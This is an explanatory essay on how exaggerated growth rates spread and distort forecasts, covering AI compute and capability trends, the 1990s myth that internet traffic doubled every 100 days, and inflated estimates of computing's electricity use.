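# How inflated growth statistics spread and distort forecasts of AI capabilities

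## What a growth rate claims and how errors in it compound

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how fast a few quantities grow: the computing power developers use for new models, test scores, the number of users, and the length of the tasks a model can finish. Forecasters estimate these growth rates from past data and extrapolate them into the future. Growth at a constant percentage compounds, so a modest error in the rate becomes a large error in the forecast within a few years. An inflated growth statistic is a published growth rate higher than the evidence supports for the quantity that readers take it to describe. Two well-documented examples concerned internet traffic in the 1990s and the electricity use of computing, and several AI figures are in dispute today. A rate that is too low misleads just as badly, and some AI trends have outpaced what forecasters assumed.

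### What a growth figure has to name

A growth figure has a definite meaning only if the reader knows which quantity is growing, which systems the analyst counted, what period the data cover, and how the analyst calculated the rate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. "Frontier" limits the count to the largest models, and the rate comes from an exponential trend through the top five.

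Even within one database, the estimated growth rate depends on which models are counted, over what period and by what method. In an earlier analysis, with data from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1x a year across all "notable" models (those that are highly cited, set records, matter historically or are widely used). For models in the top ten by compute at their release, the rate was 5.3x. For notable language models from June 2017 it was 9.5x, which Epoch attributes mostly to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Epoch's estimate for the largest models after 2018 is 4.2x a year without two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3x with them.

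Writers who repeat a figure tend to leave out what it measures. The website Globaia has the line "Compute grows five-fold each year", which matches Epoch's number but doesn't mention that it describes training compute for frontier models, or give the starting year. A reader could easily take it for the growth of the world's supply of AI chips. On Epoch's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. From the same starting point, five years of growth at 5x a year gives a result 32 times as large as growth at 2.5x.

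A growth rate is harder to check when its source gives no population, window or method. *AI and energy* (Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes, 2024), written for the World Economic Forum, gives none of these when it says that the computing power needed for "sustaining AI's growth" doubles roughly every 100 days. The World Economic Forum's short video *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?* attributes the same figure to "experts". *Chart of the week* (Jassem, 2024), a newspaper item, also gives the 100-day figure and adds that the energy AI tasks require grows by 26 to 36 per cent a year. Computing that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year, so both rates can hold only if the amount of computing per unit of energy rises at least ninefold each year. The item does not mention this.

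### Units and conversion

The same growth rate can be expressed in several units. A doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. An annual growth factor is the number the quantity is multiplied by each year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a rate in OOMs per year is the number of tenfold increases per year, which can be a fraction. Epoch's 5x a year is the same rate as a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOMs a year.

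A quantity with a doubling time of d months doubles 12/d times in a year, so its annual factor is g = 2^(12/d). Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d = 12 ln 2 / ln g

For g = 5, the doubling time is 8.32 divided by 1.61, or 5.2 months. In the table, 3.4 months is an older estimate for training compute, and 7 months comes from a measure of task length. The 12-month row is included for comparison.

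| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | OOMs per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6x | 1.10 | about 310,000x |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 | about 205,000x |
| 5.2 months | 5.0x | 0.69 | about 3,000x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 0.52 | about 380x |
| 12 months | 2.0x | 0.30 | 32x |

Rounding 3.4 months, which is about 103 days, to 100 days makes the five-year result about 50% larger, even though the top two rows look like the same rate.

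Growth of 200 per cent means that a quantity has tripled, though many people think it means the quantity has doubled. The continuous rate, the λ in the growth curve e^(λt), can also be mistaken for the percentage growth per unit of time. In an epidemic example from Plus Magazine, a λ of 0.33 per day means that cases grow by 39 per cent a day, not 33.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI has argued that doubling times are a poor unit for calculation. Suppose spending on training runs doubles every 0.6 years and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Compute per training run then doubles every 1/(1/0.6 + 1/2.5), or 0.48, years, which few people can work out in their heads. In orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, the two rates can be added, and 0.50 plus 0.12 is 0.62. OOMs also make it easier to calculate how long growth will take. Going from 10^25 to 10^30 operations is five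 OOMs, which takes five years at one OOM a year. Sevilla also points out that doubling times are very sensitive to noise. They are reciprocals of the growth rate, so a small error in a slow rate changes them a lot, and one batch of estimates at Epoch ranged from days to years. However, hardly anyone outside the field knows how much growth 0.1 OOMs is. Annual growth factors are a reasonable compromise, since they are easy to multiply and most readers understand them.

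### How two rates diverge

Take two forecasters who agree on today's level and disagree only about the doubling time, d1 months for one and d2 for the other. After T months their forecasts have grown by 2^(T/d1) and 2^(T/d2), and the ratio between them is

2^(T/d1 − T/d2)

If two forecasts start from the same level but assume doubling times of 3.4 and 5.2 months, the first is 2.3 times the second after one year, a gap that ordinary uncertainty in the data could hide. After five years (T = 60), the exponents are 17.6 and 11.5, and the ratio is 2^6.1, or roughly 70. The starting level cancels out of the ratio, so measuring today's value more carefully does not narrow the gap. The ratio doubles every d1·d2/(d2 − d1) months, which here is just under ten. A forecaster who assumes 3.4 months when the truth is 5.2 is therefore about 70 times too high after five years, and one who makes the opposite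 mistake is about 70 times too low.

### Short windows and steep trends

To estimate a growth rate, an analyst usually plots the logarithm of the quantity against time, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line, and fits a line whose slope is the rate. Real data scatter around the line. The slope therefore has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one. For n evenly spaced points over a window of length W, with independent scatter of size σ, it is

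(σ/W) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Halving the time window doubles the standard error of the estimated growth rate if the number of points stays the same, because the same scatter tilts a short line more than a long one. A shorter window usually also holds fewer points. If both halve, the standard error grows by a factor of about 2.8.

Epoch's 2024 analysis shows the effect in real data. It estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 per cent confidence interval (a range, computed from the data, that shows how uncertain the estimate is) of 3.7x to 4.6x. Since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The two estimates are close, but the shorter period's interval corresponds to doubling times from 3.4 months to more than 20 months. Over five years, that interval implies growth of between about 8-fold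 and about 230,000-fold, compared with roughly 700-fold to 2,100-fold for the longer period.

Long windows have a drawback too, because they average over real changes in the growth rate. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about 6x a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A single trend line through the whole period would match neither rate. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A rate from an old window can also be too low. The training compute of notable models grew 3.2x a year from 2010 to June 2020. A forecaster who extended that rate from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, to March 2023 would have expected less than half the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, released that month.

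Noise in growth estimates matters more because people tend to quote striking numbers over dull ones. Auction theorists call the result the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, which applies the idea to biomedical research, explains it with oil firms bidding for drilling rights. The firms' estimates of a reserve may be right on average, but the firm with the highest estimate wins, and it has usually overestimated. Similarly, suppose ten analysts independently measure a trend whose true rate is 4x a year. With errors as large as those in Epoch's short window, the steepest of the ten estimates would typically be around 10x. With long-window errors, it would be about 4.4x. Since the steepest estimate is also the most likely to be quoted, quoted rates will tend to be too high, especially when they come from short windows.

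Estimates of how fast the price of using AI models falls vary widely. Epoch AI measured the price of a fixed level of performance on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks used to score AI models) and found that it fell by 9x to 900x a year. The fastest decline was for GPT-4o-level performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, where the fitted price fell from $11.09 to $0.21 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). That estimate rests on four models released over seven months of 2024. For performance at the level of the older GPT-4 on the same questions, with 21 months of data, the price fell 40x a year. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a later and broader study, found declines of 5x to 10x a year. The 900x rate may describe those seven months well enough, but it is a poor guide to AI prices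 in general.

### Four forms of inflation

The simplest kind of inflated statistic is wrong from the start. A writer who turns "5x a year" into "500 per cent growth" has published a rate of 6x a year, because 500 per cent growth adds five times the original amount to the original. After five years, a projection at 6x is about 2.5 times as large as one at 5x.

Other figures were once correct but are now out of date. The growth rate of 6x a year for new computing capacity, for example, describes 2023. The review *Intelligent Computing* (2022) first ties the 3.4-month doubling time to top models between 2012 and 2018, but then applies it to the whole period up to GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

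Applying a growth rate to a different quantity is an error that is harder to spot, because the number itself stays correct. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from the finding that the difficulty of tasks models can complete, measured by length, doubles every 7 months. A few lines later, it refers to "AI capabilities doubling every 7 months", then to systems "over three times more capable each year" and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, but the paper gives no reason to think that a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which is linear growth with no fixed doubling time. Neither scale is the true measure of capability, so "a thousand times as capable"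 has no meaning unless someone chooses a scale and justifies it.

Last, a rate can depend on a modelling choice that the data do not settle. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to task-length data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had fitted an exponential to the same data. It had also considered sigmoids, but placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed. The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, so data from that part reveal very little about the height of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues aimed to show that the exponential forecasts are fragile, and they offered no rigorous forecast of their own. Their sigmoid is equally fragile, and the ECI, which is a different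 quantity, showed no flattening by November 2026. A writer inflates an exponential rate by presenting it as a finding of the data alone when a slower curve fits the evidence about as well.

A rate can sound extreme without having any of these faults. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. In 2024, Epoch tested rates of this size by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x to 5x a year gave 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations for the date of GPT-4's release, a range that includes Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The test is a little generous because the data behind the rates included GPT-4. With only data from before GPT-3, the candidate rates ran from about 3x to 7x a year, a much wider range that still contained the result.

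Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported an even more extreme growth rate in October 2026. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, had recently been doubling roughly every month, which is about 4,100x a year. The rate comes from a breakpoint fit, which lets the slope change partway through the data, so it describes only the latest stretch. It is not inflated as a description of some months in 2026, but it would be if a reader took it for a forecast. OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on such agents by mid-August. Twelve more monthly doublings would bring that to about $2.5 million a day.

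## A brief spurt taken for a lasting rate in 1990s Internet traffic

In the late 1990s officials, executives and reporters kept repeating that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, the same doubling time that some writers now give for AI computing. The claim had been about right for 1995 and 1996, when traffic on the American backbones, the long-distance lines that connect local networks, grew roughly 100-fold, doubling every 3.6 months. Before that, traffic had doubled about once a year, and it returned to that rate in 1997. People were still citing the faster rate in late 2000, nearly four years after it had stopped being true.

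### A gap in the statistics

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the main backbone, NSFNET, and published good statistics on its traffic. Commercial carriers then took over, just as the fastest growth began, and most of them did not publish their figures. In *Internet measurement* (2001), a talk for the research centre CAIDA, kc claffy complained that there had been no real data since 1995 because providers would not release any, "if they even had it".

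Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, compiled what traffic data they could. The traffic figures below come from their *Growth of the Internet* (2001), and the growth factors are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| December of | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0x |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2x |
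| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9x |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0x |
| 1995 | unknown | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | about 92x in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2x |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0x |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0x |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1x |

The rows up to 1994 cover only NSFNET, so a little of the jump after that year may come from counting more networks. Most of the jump was real. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing had turned a tool for academics into a consumer service, as Yochi Dreazen explained in the Wall Street Journal report *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002).

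Extrapolating from recent growth could have produced forecasts that were far too low or far too high, depending on when they were made. At the end of 1994, a forecaster had four years of excellent data showing a steady doubling, and would have projected about 1,000 terabytes a month for December 2000. That was 20 to 35 times too low because the spurt had not yet happened. A forecaster who extended the tenfold annual growth of 1995 and 1996 would have projected 15 million terabytes a month, about 400 to 750 times too high.

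### From one company's network to the whole internet

The 100-day figure came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom that ran one of the largest backbones. The first formal mention Dreazen found was in a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as estimating that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. A September 2002 report by an industry association, described in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, cites a slightly earlier mention in a WorldCom press release of February 1997. The report also found that the data in the Inktomi paper ended in 1996, so they covered the spurt but nothing after it.

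The US Department of Commerce repeated the number in April 1998 in a report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. On page 8, the report attributes the figure to UUNET, which "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days". On page 2, in a list of examples of rapid growth, it omits the company and states the estimate as fact: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." The endnotes to both passages cite only the Inktomi paper. One of them defines traffic as all the bits going across "the network", without specifying whose. The report warned that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find and that it would use company examples instead, but few people who quoted the line about traffic included that warning.

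Press coverage left out UUNET. An April 1998 AP story began, "Traffic on the Internet is doubling every 100 days, the government said Wednesday." A month later, a local newspaper column, *Every 100 Days* (Curt, 1998), said this was the line from the report that had "stuck". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, also repeated the figure, and Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies' versions.

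People also began applying a growth rate measured up to 1996 to the whole second half of the decade. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months "over the past five years". James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that a doubling every three or four months proved the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand.

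Even people with easy access to better numbers used the figure. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange (LINX), where networks hand traffic to one another, said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, checked this against LINX's own website and found a doubling time of between 180 and 230 days. Part of that growth came from new members joining the exchange, as a contributor pointed out in a discussion with Patrick Gilmore (2010) on an engineers' mailing list. That part was weak evidence of how fast traffic was growing across the internet.

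People also substituted capacity, the most that the links could carry, for the traffic they actually carried. Odlyzko documented this in 2010 in *off-topic*, a discussion on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). At Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNET's network, measured as the length of its lines multiplied by their speed, doubled every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. By then his traffic figure agreed with Coffman and Odlyzko's.

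Even insiders could confuse traffic with capacity. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, about the growth of traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity. Odlyzko concluded from the transcript that each man thought they were discussing the same thing. Dreazen's sources, however, told him that UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom officials replied that the number had always referred to the capacity of the company's own backbone and that they had not intended to mislead anyone.

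The change from one company to the whole internet seems to have happened between the Inktomi paper and the Commerce Department's report. O'Dell's estimate in the paper was for "network traffic", according to Dreazen, while the report has "Internet traffic". The change from capacity to traffic is less clear. O'Dell may well have meant traffic in 1997, since traffic really had been growing that fast.

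### Odlyzko's plausibility test

No one needed the carriers' private data to see that the rate could not have lasted. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, an essay first published in November 2000, started from the last good measurement, about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. A doubling every three months is four doublings a year, or a factor of 16. Over the six years to the end of 2000 that compounds to 16^6, nearly 17 million. Odlyzko rounded down to 16 million:

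15 terabytes × 16 million = 240 million terabytes, or 240 exabytes, a month

He then divided this by 500 million internet users, a generous count that set the whole world's users against American backbones alone:

240 exabytes ÷ 500 million = 480 gigabytes a month for each user

A gigabyte is 8 billion bits and a month has about 2.6 million seconds, so each user would have needed 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second. They were online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, or roughly 200 bits per second over the whole day. For such a user, the claim was too high by a factor of about 7,000. Many companies had faster lines, but the standard one carried at most 1.5 million bits per second, shared by the entire company.

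The result depends heavily on the exact doubling time. With 100 days instead of three months, the annual growth factor falls to 12.55 and each user's share to about 360,000 bits per second, still 13 times a modem's top speed. With four months, each user's share falls to about 23,000 bits per second, which a modem could just manage if it stayed connected all the time. Coffman and Odlyzko called the four-month version only slightly less absurd, but it gives a share 64 times smaller than the three-month version does. That share is still more than 100 times what a home user actually consumed.

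The test also needed time to become decisive. In early 1998, applying it to the Commerce Department's claim would have meant projecting three years of growth at 12.55x a year from 15 terabytes a month. That gives about 30,000 terabytes a month, or 300 megabytes for each of the 100 million users the department counted. A typical home account downloaded around 56 megabytes a month, judging by the connection times and speeds that Coffman and Odlyzko gathered that year. The fivefold gap should have raised suspicion, but heavy use in offices might still have explained it, as it no longer could by 2000.

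The arithmetic rules out Boyne's claim that the rate held for the whole period. It can't refute Hundt's claim about 1999 alone, because one unusual year would not push the total past what users could have downloaded. Refuting that claim required an estimate of the traffic.

Some defenders of the figure said it applied to capacity, so Odlyzko tested that too. At the end of 1994, the backbone was equivalent to a little more than two coast-to-coast links of 45 million bits per second each. Multiplying that by 17 million gives over 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 billion bits per second each, far more than all the fibre in the ground could carry.

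Odlyzko also tested the weaker claim that UUNET's capacity grew eightfold each year. In early 2001 the company said it had enough 622-megabit lines to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. In his slides, Odlyzko calculated from this that UUNET would have had an eighth of a mile of such line in December 1994, but he mistakenly used seven years of growth instead of six. The correct figure is about one mile, equivalent to some 400 miles of the 1.5-megabit lines common at the time. That would not have reached from New York to Chicago, so the claim still fails for a national carrier, though by a smaller margin. Eightfold growth may have held for a year or two.

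### Estimating traffic from fragments

The first published correction came only six months after the Commerce Department's report. In October 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, named the report and said its growth rate came from a brief and anomalous period. They had noticed that Sidgmore's own figures were hard to reconcile. He said in one interview that each year WorldCom's internet revenues were doubling and the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices to anywhere near a fifth, so both could be true only if something odd was happening to the network.

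Coffman and Odlyzko made their own estimate from several partial sources. About 20 million home accounts, online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits per second, would generate around 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least double that. A separate calculation started with traffic through the public exchange points, which did publish statistics and together carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They guessed that half of all backbone traffic stayed inside one provider's network and that 40 per cent of the rest passed through private connections. That left 30 per cent of all backbone traffic for the public exchanges, which implied a total of 4,000 terabytes a month.

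Both percentages were guesses, and the estimated traffic level depends on them. Their later table gives 1,500 terabytes for December 1996, less than the 1,800 that the first paper gave for the middle of that year. The growth rate is more reliable, because a guessed share cancels out as long as it stays constant. Traffic through the exchanges roughly doubled each year from late 1996 to April 1998. If providers were moving traffic to private connections then, the true rate was somewhat higher.

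Coffman and Odlyzko were still unsure of the exact rate, so they used "doubling each year" for anything between 70 and 150 per cent growth, which means a doubling time of between 9 and 16 months. Over four years, traffic would grow 8-fold at the lowest of these rates and 39-fold at the highest. If it doubled every 100 days, it would grow about 25,000-fold, so even a very rough estimate was enough to reject the popular figure. Other analysts' estimates were broadly similar. J. P. Morgan and McKinsey put growth close to 100 per cent a year, and the consultancy RHK put it at 200 per cent. Odlyzko thought that the US Department of Justice probably had the best statistics, collected when it reviewed WorldCom's proposed merger with Sprint, but these were not public.

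One network, SWITCH, which connects Swiss universities, did give Odlyzko clean records for the link that carried its traffic from the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew by a steady 88 per cent a year, while its capacity grew by 165 per cent a year. Over the whole period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold. Anyone who took the growth in capacity for growth in traffic would have overstated the rise in traffic about fivefold, even though the data were accurate.

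SWITCH's records are also evidence against the popular idea that users would fill any link as soon as a carrier enlarged it. The link was badly congested in late 1998. When its capacity tripled that December, traffic rose briefly and then went back to its usual rate. JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced within days that afternoon usage was exceeding 80 of the 90 megabits per second available. The press release had picked out the busiest moments. Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily totals and found that traffic had risen by less than a third and that the link was running at about 34 per cent of capacity on weekdays, down from 58.

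### What the network engineers knew

In August 2010 Odlyzko asked NANOG's members what they had believed during the boom. His summary divides the respondents roughly into two groups. People who had entered the business late, or had worked for small providers, tended to take the 100-day figure seriously. Their own networks had sometimes grown that fast or faster, and one person remembered traffic rising 1,000-fold in two years. Veterans of the large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that the figure was false, because they could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them, heard from salespeople which customers it had won, and heard from suppliers how much equipment it was buying.

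They did not say so in public, or even on NANOG's own list. Several said that they felt loyal to a small professional community and did not want to criticize a colleague in front of newcomers. The figure was also useful. It had pushed equipment makers and local phone companies to work faster in the mid-1990s, when it was true, and later it helped engineers win arguments over budgets. At Genuity, another large provider, senior management decided not to speak out because customers might suspect that the company was merely losing market share.

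Odlyzko had seen the budget motive firsthand. At the end of 2000, the managers of WorldNet, AT&T's internet service, called him in. They had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year, and some customers had asked why AT&T's own researchers said it only doubled. The managers had never heard of the research. Odlyzko persuaded them that it was right, and was surprised that many were disappointed. AT&T's internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was shrinking if total traffic grew tenfold, but doubling each year if total traffic only doubled. The disappointing part was that saying AT&T was falling behind had been a good way to get money from the corporation.

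Odlyzko calls this "information viscosity", meaning that important information spreads slowly or not at all, even though it is not secret. At AT&T it had not passed between two parts of the same company. He saw the same pattern in how managers thought about congestion. Engineers knew that most data links were lightly used, but when they wanted an upgrade they reported 80 per cent utilisation without explaining that this was the figure for the peak hour on a single link. "Few people were lying," he wrote, but many had reasons not to correct their superiors' false impressions.

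The engineers also identified a coincidence that made the claim more believable. Traffic growth had slowed in 1997 partly because the equipment to carry more traffic was not available. Manufacturers and carriers then caught up, and capacity surged in 1997 and 1998, just after traffic had stopped surging, so anyone watching construction would have seen explosive growth continuing.

This testimony came from volunteers recalling events ten years earlier. Much of it was given privately, and Odlyzko summarised it. Some memories conflicted with the documents. Two members recalled O'Dell saying nine months, not 100 days, and one of them reported that O'Dell remembered it that way too. Odlyzko had records of the 100-day figure but knew of none for nine months. The veterans' disbelief may also have grown stronger in hindsight, although they had specific reasons for it.

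### The case for UUNET

Jessica Yu, who had worked at the provider ANSnet and then at UUNET, objected to how Odlyzko had framed his question. She had heard O'Dell present the 100-day figure and understood him to mean UUNET's traffic. Each provider could measure only its own backbone, so she doubted he would have made a claim about the entire internet. She added in a later message that if the prediction came from a period of abnormal growth, it was unfair to assume he had set out to mislead the public.

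Jeff Young and Nick Hilliard supported parts of this. Young considered a doubling in 9 to 12 months reasonable for the period and suggested that a backlog of customer connections might have produced a short spike. Hilliard thought that most networks had occasionally doubled within 100 days, and noted that nobody had specified whether the claim referred to total bytes or to the daily peak. Young disagreed with Yu on one point, however. He wrote that the largest providers could make a reasonable estimate of the internet's size because they knew how much of their traffic stayed on their own networks and how much went elsewhere.

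Odlyzko accepted that O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly been talking about UUNET alone, though he thought they meant its capacity. Sidgmore said in 1998 that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. The two men most associated with the figure may therefore never have made the famous claim.

The company as a whole is harder to excuse. Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, made a claim about "Internet usage" over five years that was false by any measure. The capacity figures are also open to question. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, in *Des bulles et de la crédulité* (2010), summarises a paper in which Odlyzko found that UUNET's public statements contradicted its filings with the US financial regulator and understated its earlier capacity, so that the growth looked steeper. WorldCom had little reason to correct the reports and news stories that attributed its growth rate to the whole internet.

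### The figure and the fibre glut

By 2002 the industry had collapsed, and most of the long-haul carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Dreazen reported that more than a dozen companies had built expensive networks, that only 2.7 per cent of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, and that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 per cent in each of the previous two years. Dreazen called the traffic figure perhaps the most damaging myth of the technology boom.

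The myth was clearly part of the case for building networks. Crowe used it to argue to investors that demand would outrun supply, and a company that believed him would have expected to fill almost any network. Odlyzko wrote that the myth "surely" helped to inflate the price of optical networking stocks, but he was less sure about technology shares in general. He also thought it had misdirected engineering. Networks would need elaborate schemes for rationing access if demand always exceeded supply, so researchers worked on those schemes, when users mainly wanted fast, lightly loaded links.

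We can't know exactly how much of the overinvestment the figure caused, because other factors may also have contributed. Investment banks earned large fees from funding the new carriers, which gave them their own reason to promote them. Equipment makers were rapidly increasing how much data a single fibre could carry, which would have produced spare capacity even if demand had been forecast correctly. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that blaming the statistic was like blaming the man with the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. He said no one had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks.

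Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt even though it had planned on demand doubling about once a year, close to the true rate. It had also assumed that competitors would struggle to get the ships, permits and special fibre they needed, but many competitors, often drawn in by claims of faster growth, obtained them.

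## Growth multiplied by a fixed cost in forecasts of computing's electricity use

In May 1999 Peter Huber, a Forbes columnist, and Mark Mills, a technology consultant, used the internet traffic myth in a forecast about electricity. In their Forbes article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", they wrote that web traffic "has indeed been doubling every three months". They estimated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8 per cent of US electricity, and that all computing, including the internet, used 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. The full text of the article opens *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of emails and letters about it.

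Computing's electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by its energy intensity, the energy each unit of computing takes. A forecaster who extends the growth in computing but keeps the intensity fixed will overestimate electricity use whenever machines become more efficient. Huber and Mills knew that machines were improving, but asserted without a calculation that demand was "outrunning any efficiency gains". Their own examples made the claim look doubtful. They expected the leading chip of about 2009 to have 67 times as many transistors as the chip of 1999 and run 4.5 times as fast, on 175 watts instead of 90. Multiplying transistors by speed, a crude measure of computing, gives about 300 times the computing for about twice the power.

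### The item-by-item recalculation

Mills had taken the 8 per cent from a report he wrote for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal industry's Western Fuels Association. Jonathan Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which had studied the electricity use of office equipment for years, checked the report line by line in December 1999. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) cut the total from 295 to 36 TWh, a factor of eight.

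| Category | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 0.8 million, not 4 million, at a fifth of the power |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Worked out from call minutes |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and fewer hours online |
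| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 300 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 50 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | A fifth of the energy per PC |

Mills overcounted servers. He started from an article about 5 million web sites and treated most of them as separate servers, although one server can host dozens of sites. He also overstated power ratings. He assumed that a typical mainframe drew 125 kilowatts before cooling, close to the 150 kilowatts of Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, which was among the most powerful in the world.

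The memo contains guesses too. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per server, and they chose seven hours of home use a week because surveys ranged from two to twelve. They called the results preliminary. But several of their choices favoured Mills. For example, they allowed 200 watts for a PC and its accessories, when a recent machine had averaged about 40 watts and a typical monitor used 90. They also tested only his estimate of current use, not his forecast.

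Mills defended his figures before a congressional subcommittee in February 2000. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) reprinted his testimony with replies. Mills argued that Americans had installed a trillion dollars' worth of hardware in three years and that every piece of it plugged into a wall somewhere. Koomey answered that spending is a poor guide to electricity use. Buyers were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier, but each mainframe used less than half as much power.

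Mills had better evidence from a government survey. He told Lovins, an energy-efficiency researcher, that it had found computers in commercial buildings using the equivalent of 4 per cent of national supply in 1995. If he described it correctly, the survey is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's full count of June 2000, which put all office, telecoms and network equipment, including its manufacture, at about 3 per cent. National totals were more consistent with the lower figure. A new load as large as Mills described should have raised growth in electricity use, but retail sales had grown 2.6 per cent a year from 1985 to 1995 and only 2.1 per cent a year since. Koomey did not treat this as proof, because many other things affect total demand. A separate study by the consultants Arthur D. Little later supported Berkeley Lab's estimates.

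### Three more years in circulation

People kept using the original figures after they were corrected. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) lists 14 news stories, editorials and investment bank reports that repeated them with little or no sign that anyone disagreed. USA Today printed a correction in October 2000, but in May 2002 Newsweek still said computers used 15 per cent of US electricity. Two publications attributed the estimate to the Energy Information Administration, whose head had told Congress that Mills's number was much too high. The figures also led one large maker of power generators to expect faster growth in demand and consider changing its strategy in 2000, until researchers showed it the measured data.

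Hardly anyone seems to have checked what the forecast implied. For computing to go from 13 to 50 per cent of US electricity in 11 years, its use had to grow about 15 per cent a year if total demand followed the official projection. All other uses would have to shrink by a third, while the number of households rose 12 per cent and industrial output 32 per cent. Mills assumed faster growth in total demand than the official projection did. In that case computing had to grow 17 per cent a year, and other uses still had to fall by more than 15 per cent.

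Data centres used about 2 per cent of US electricity in 2010, according to a later paper by Koomey that Trellis reported on. Huber and Mills had also counted PCs and much else, but adding any plausible amount for those would not bring the total near half. Koomey later complained, in *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, that Mills was making some of the same claims again.

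### Two rates that nearly cancelled

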